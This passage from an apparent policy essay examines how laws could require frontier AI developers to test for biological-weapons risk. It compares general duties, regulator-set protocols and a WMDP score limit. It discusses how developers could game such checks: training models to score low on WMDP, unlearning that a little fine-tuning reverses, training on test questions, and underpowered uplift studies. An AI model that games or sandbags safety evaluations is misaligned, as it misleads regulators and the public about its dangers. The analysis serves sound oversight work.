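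These figures warrant some caution because AI models did much of the coding, no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, and the coders often disagreed about whether an explanation was only partial. Zhu also left five other Anthropic revisions out of the percentages because the company had published marked-up texts showing every edit. The proposed remedy is a simple requirement that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

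### How far the published tests differ

Companies that test for the same danger use different evidence and report it on different scales, so their ratings do not show which model is the most dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026) describes some of these ratings. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.8 as possibly able to help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but not as able to help experts develop new ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its "critical capability level" but above an alert threshold.

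The tests also differ in depth. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used automated tests and panels of experts who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. In chemistry, two experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), prepared under Meta's framework, covers public and private tests of knowledge and experimental design and acknowledges that they are not comprehensive.

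The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates that model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited". It draws on tests of knowledge, agentic ability and refusals, and on a study of how much the model helped people. But its conclusion rests on a comparison with models that anyone can already download, and it finds that Beam adds little. Under this approach, a dangerous model can receive a low rating if an equally dangerous one is already available. Anthropic's policy also requires an assessment of absolute risk, even where other companies' models pose a similar risk.

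Some of the variety in testing methods is useful while nobody knows which methods are best. The variety is harder to defend when outsiders cannot examine the methods, and Epoch AI found that most biological evaluations other than the public benchmarks were very opaque. Companies may have a good reason for withholding details, since a detailed account of a test about weapons could help someone build one.

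### When the regulated company runs the test

Most of the law on cost-benefit analysis assumes that a public agency does the analysis. If Congress leaves the discount rate open, EPA or the White House chooses it. Their choice may be political, as the 2025 and 2026 changes showed, but EPA does not profit from the factories it regulates, and a court may require it to explain its choice.

An AI developer usually tests its own product. If the law does not set the testing method and creates no regulator able to judge the results, the company chooses the test, runs it and decides what the result means. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow cases, such as when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and redacts important information. OpenAI's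 *Preparedness Framework* gives a similar supervisory role to an internal group of company leaders.

Companies in other industries also test their own products, but either an official method applies or an official can reject the results. Drug companies run trials, and the FDA reviews the results before a drug goes on sale. EU chemical companies commission laboratory studies, generally using methods that the European Commission has approved or recognised. For bank stress tests, the Federal Reserve runs the models itself.

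Schuett and colleagues paired abstract requirements with close supervision for this reason. They wanted regulators to have investigative powers and suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They also urged governments to hire more experts quickly. California and New York have adopted abstract requirements with much less supervision. The EU has gone further than either state in supervision, because its AI Office can test models itself and order changes.

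Regulators now have somewhat more information about AI developers than they used to. Under the EU code, developers must send the AI Office each change to their frameworks within five business days, and California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether regulators have enough experts to use this material, and requiring reports does not provide staff who can find mistakes in them.

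METR's review of an early 2026 Anthropic risk report suggests that judging a company's tests is easier than designing better ones. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by then. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR could identify this reliance without having a better test to offer. But METR specialises in such tests, and an ordinary government inspector might not have known what to ask.

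Saturation remained a problem later in the year. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated and that the company was less confident in rating the risk from automated research as low.

The assumption that developers can handle uncertainty is the easiest to accept. California's main duties apply only to large companies, which can afford repeated tests and lawyers. Those lawyers can also argue for the most lenient reading of a vague duty.

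### A testing duty in three versions

Suppose a legislature had decided in 2024 that developers must test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. It could have written the duty in any of these ways:

- **General duty:** "Before releasing a model, a developer shall take reasonable care to test whether it could materially help a person make a biological weapon."
- **Regulator-set protocol:** "The developer shall carry out this test under a protocol that the agency publishes and reviews at least once a year."
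- **Named test:** "A developer shall not release a model that correctly answers more than 85% of the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark."

WMDP, published in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly that year, so a legal limit of 85% on that score would have allowed the models then on sale.

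#### The general duty

The general duty would have let developers immediately replace tests that had stopped being useful. By late 2026, one company might use expert panels and laboratory trials while another relied on cheaper tests and a comparison with downloadable models. Both could say they had taken reasonable care. Without a regulator able to compare them, a judge might not consider whether they had until after something had gone wrong.

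The duty also does not specify what a developer should do about an unclear result. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A careful company and a careless one could read the same evidence differently, and both could release their models.

#### The regulator-set protocol

An agency could have started in 2024 with question sets and a small trial, then added harder tasks as models improved. It could also have set standards for uplift studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes measuring a model's help against what people can achieve with internet searches and other public sources, in scenarios that could cause at least 100 casualties. It also criticises earlier company assessments that lacked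 control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance.

If a law treats "no statistically significant effect" as a pass, a developer can improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. Suppose 10% of people complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 20% would with a model's help. A study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 in each group, it would usually find no significant effect, even though the model had doubled the success rate. A protocol could prevent developers from using such small groups by setting a minimum size.

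This version's weakness is that it depends on the agency. EPA has usually missed its five-year deadlines for reviewing air standards, and an annual AI review would be more demanding. A new administration could also weaken the protocol, much as EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. The statute could reduce the danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and consult independent scientists. It could also require developers to add a better test when the official one has clearly stopped working.

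#### The named test

Within about a year, the 85% limit would have forbidden the release of Grok 4 because of a few percentage points on a multiple-choice test. xAI reported a score of about 87% for the model in 2025. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that benchmarks can become policy instruments in practice and argues that people should treat them as claims about measurement, not as neutral tests. Answering WMDP's questions correctly is some evidence of dangerous knowledge, but it does not show that a model could guide someone through the work.

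Developers could also have trained their models to score low on the test. The WMDP paper described a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models. It reduced one small model's biology score from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Later in 2024 another group found that a little further training, on as few as ten unrelated examples, restored most of the lost ability. A developer might therefore have passed with a low score without making its model much safer, and anyone who could retrain the model might have undone the change.

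The named test would have been more useful with a milder consequence. If a score above 85% had required stronger safeguards instead of forbidding release, most frontier models would probably have needed those safeguards by late 2026. Anthropic began applying stricter protections in May 2025 as a precaution, though it could not be sure its models had crossed the threshold. Regulators can still use a saturated test to trigger a sensible minimum precaution, but they can no longer use it to tell which models need more.

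| | General duty | Regulator-set protocol | Named test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method in 2024 | Each developer's choice | Probably question sets and a small trial | WMDP |
| Method in late 2026 | Thorough at some companies, thin at others | The agency's latest version | WMDP |
| Likely failure | Weak tests go unchallenged | The agency falls behind or weakens the protocol | The law blocks most new models, or developers train to the test |
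| Who can correct it | Developers, or a court | The agency | The legislature |

The regulator-set protocol would probably have worked best under a competent agency that kept its deadlines. Under a weak agency, it could have been little better than the general duty, and the agency might have officially approved poor tests. The named test would have been the easiest to enforce, but it would also have been the first to need a new law.

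### What legislators could fix now

Legislators could already fix some testing requirements in law without fixing the whole method. They could set when tests must happen and require access for outside testers, disclosure of methods and a minimum effort to draw out a model's capabilities. The case for doing so is that these requirements would remain useful whichever biology test turned out to be best. US drug law offers a precedent. In 2022 Congress replaced the 1962 wording on animal tests, but companies must still submit safety reports before they test a drug on people.

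Access for outside testers is the most urgent issue because they cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Anthropic gave outside organisations an early version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of the model's overall biological risk. A statute could guarantee qualified testers a version without safeguards and enough time to test it, and let them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

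The law could require tests before a company uses a powerful model widely inside its own business, as well as before release, because such a model might help automate AI research months before the public sees it. The law could also require new tests after further training that substantially changes what a model can do, which would restore part of what OpenAI dropped in 2025.

Developers could disclose which version they tested, how many attempts they allowed, which tools they provided, how many people took part and what result they had decided in advance would be concerning. Schuett and colleagues already thought specific reporting rules were feasible. Zhu's proposed list of changes would suit such rules well, because a reader can check it against the old and new texts without knowing which test is best.

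The main reply is that even these requirements can become outdated or cause harm. Few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and giving each of them a version without safeguards creates another opportunity for theft. Publishing too much detail about the tests could help an attacker, or let developers train their models on the questions. A fixed waiting period could delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

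Most of these objections concern the details. A law could require secure facilities and let a regulator license the testers. Developers could give the regulator the full methods in confidence and publish a summary. The law could also shorten the waiting period for a model that differs little from one already tested.

A minimum standard for elicitation is harder to write into law. A requirement of 100 attempts might be more than enough for one task and too few for another, and developers might treat it as a maximum. Legislators could instead require developers to put at least as much effort into elicitation as they put into improving the model's performance for customers, and to test a version that does not refuse requests. That standard would rise as developers' methods improved, but a regulator would need enough expertise and access to tell whether a developer had met it.
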